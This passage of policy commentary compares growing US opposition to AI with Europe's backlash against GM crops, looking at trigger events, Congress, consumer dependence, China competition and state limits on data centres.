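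AI now meets some of these conditions. It has had trigger events, and the Hugging Face break-in is far more relevant to the dangers of AI than mad cow disease was to soya. Hostile opinion has grown about as quickly as it did in Europe. The critics also have sympathisers in office, but Trump opposes them and can veto federal laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and that the bill they are most likely to advance would override only the weaker state laws.

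AI critics have no equivalent of the supermarkets in the dispute over GM crops, because no single group of shops stands between AI developers and their customers. More than a billion people use AI, and half of Americans say it is good for them personally, so joining a boycott would mean giving up something they value. GM crops also had little strategic importance, whereas most Americans want the US to stay ahead of China in AI.

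European governments could stop a crop from being sold by refusing to approve it. An American state cannot stop a new model this way, because developers do not need its permission to train or release one. They do need permission to build data centres, and that is where opponents have won outright. But analysts told Reuters that these projects may move to other states, an option a company did not have when most of Europe had refused its crop.
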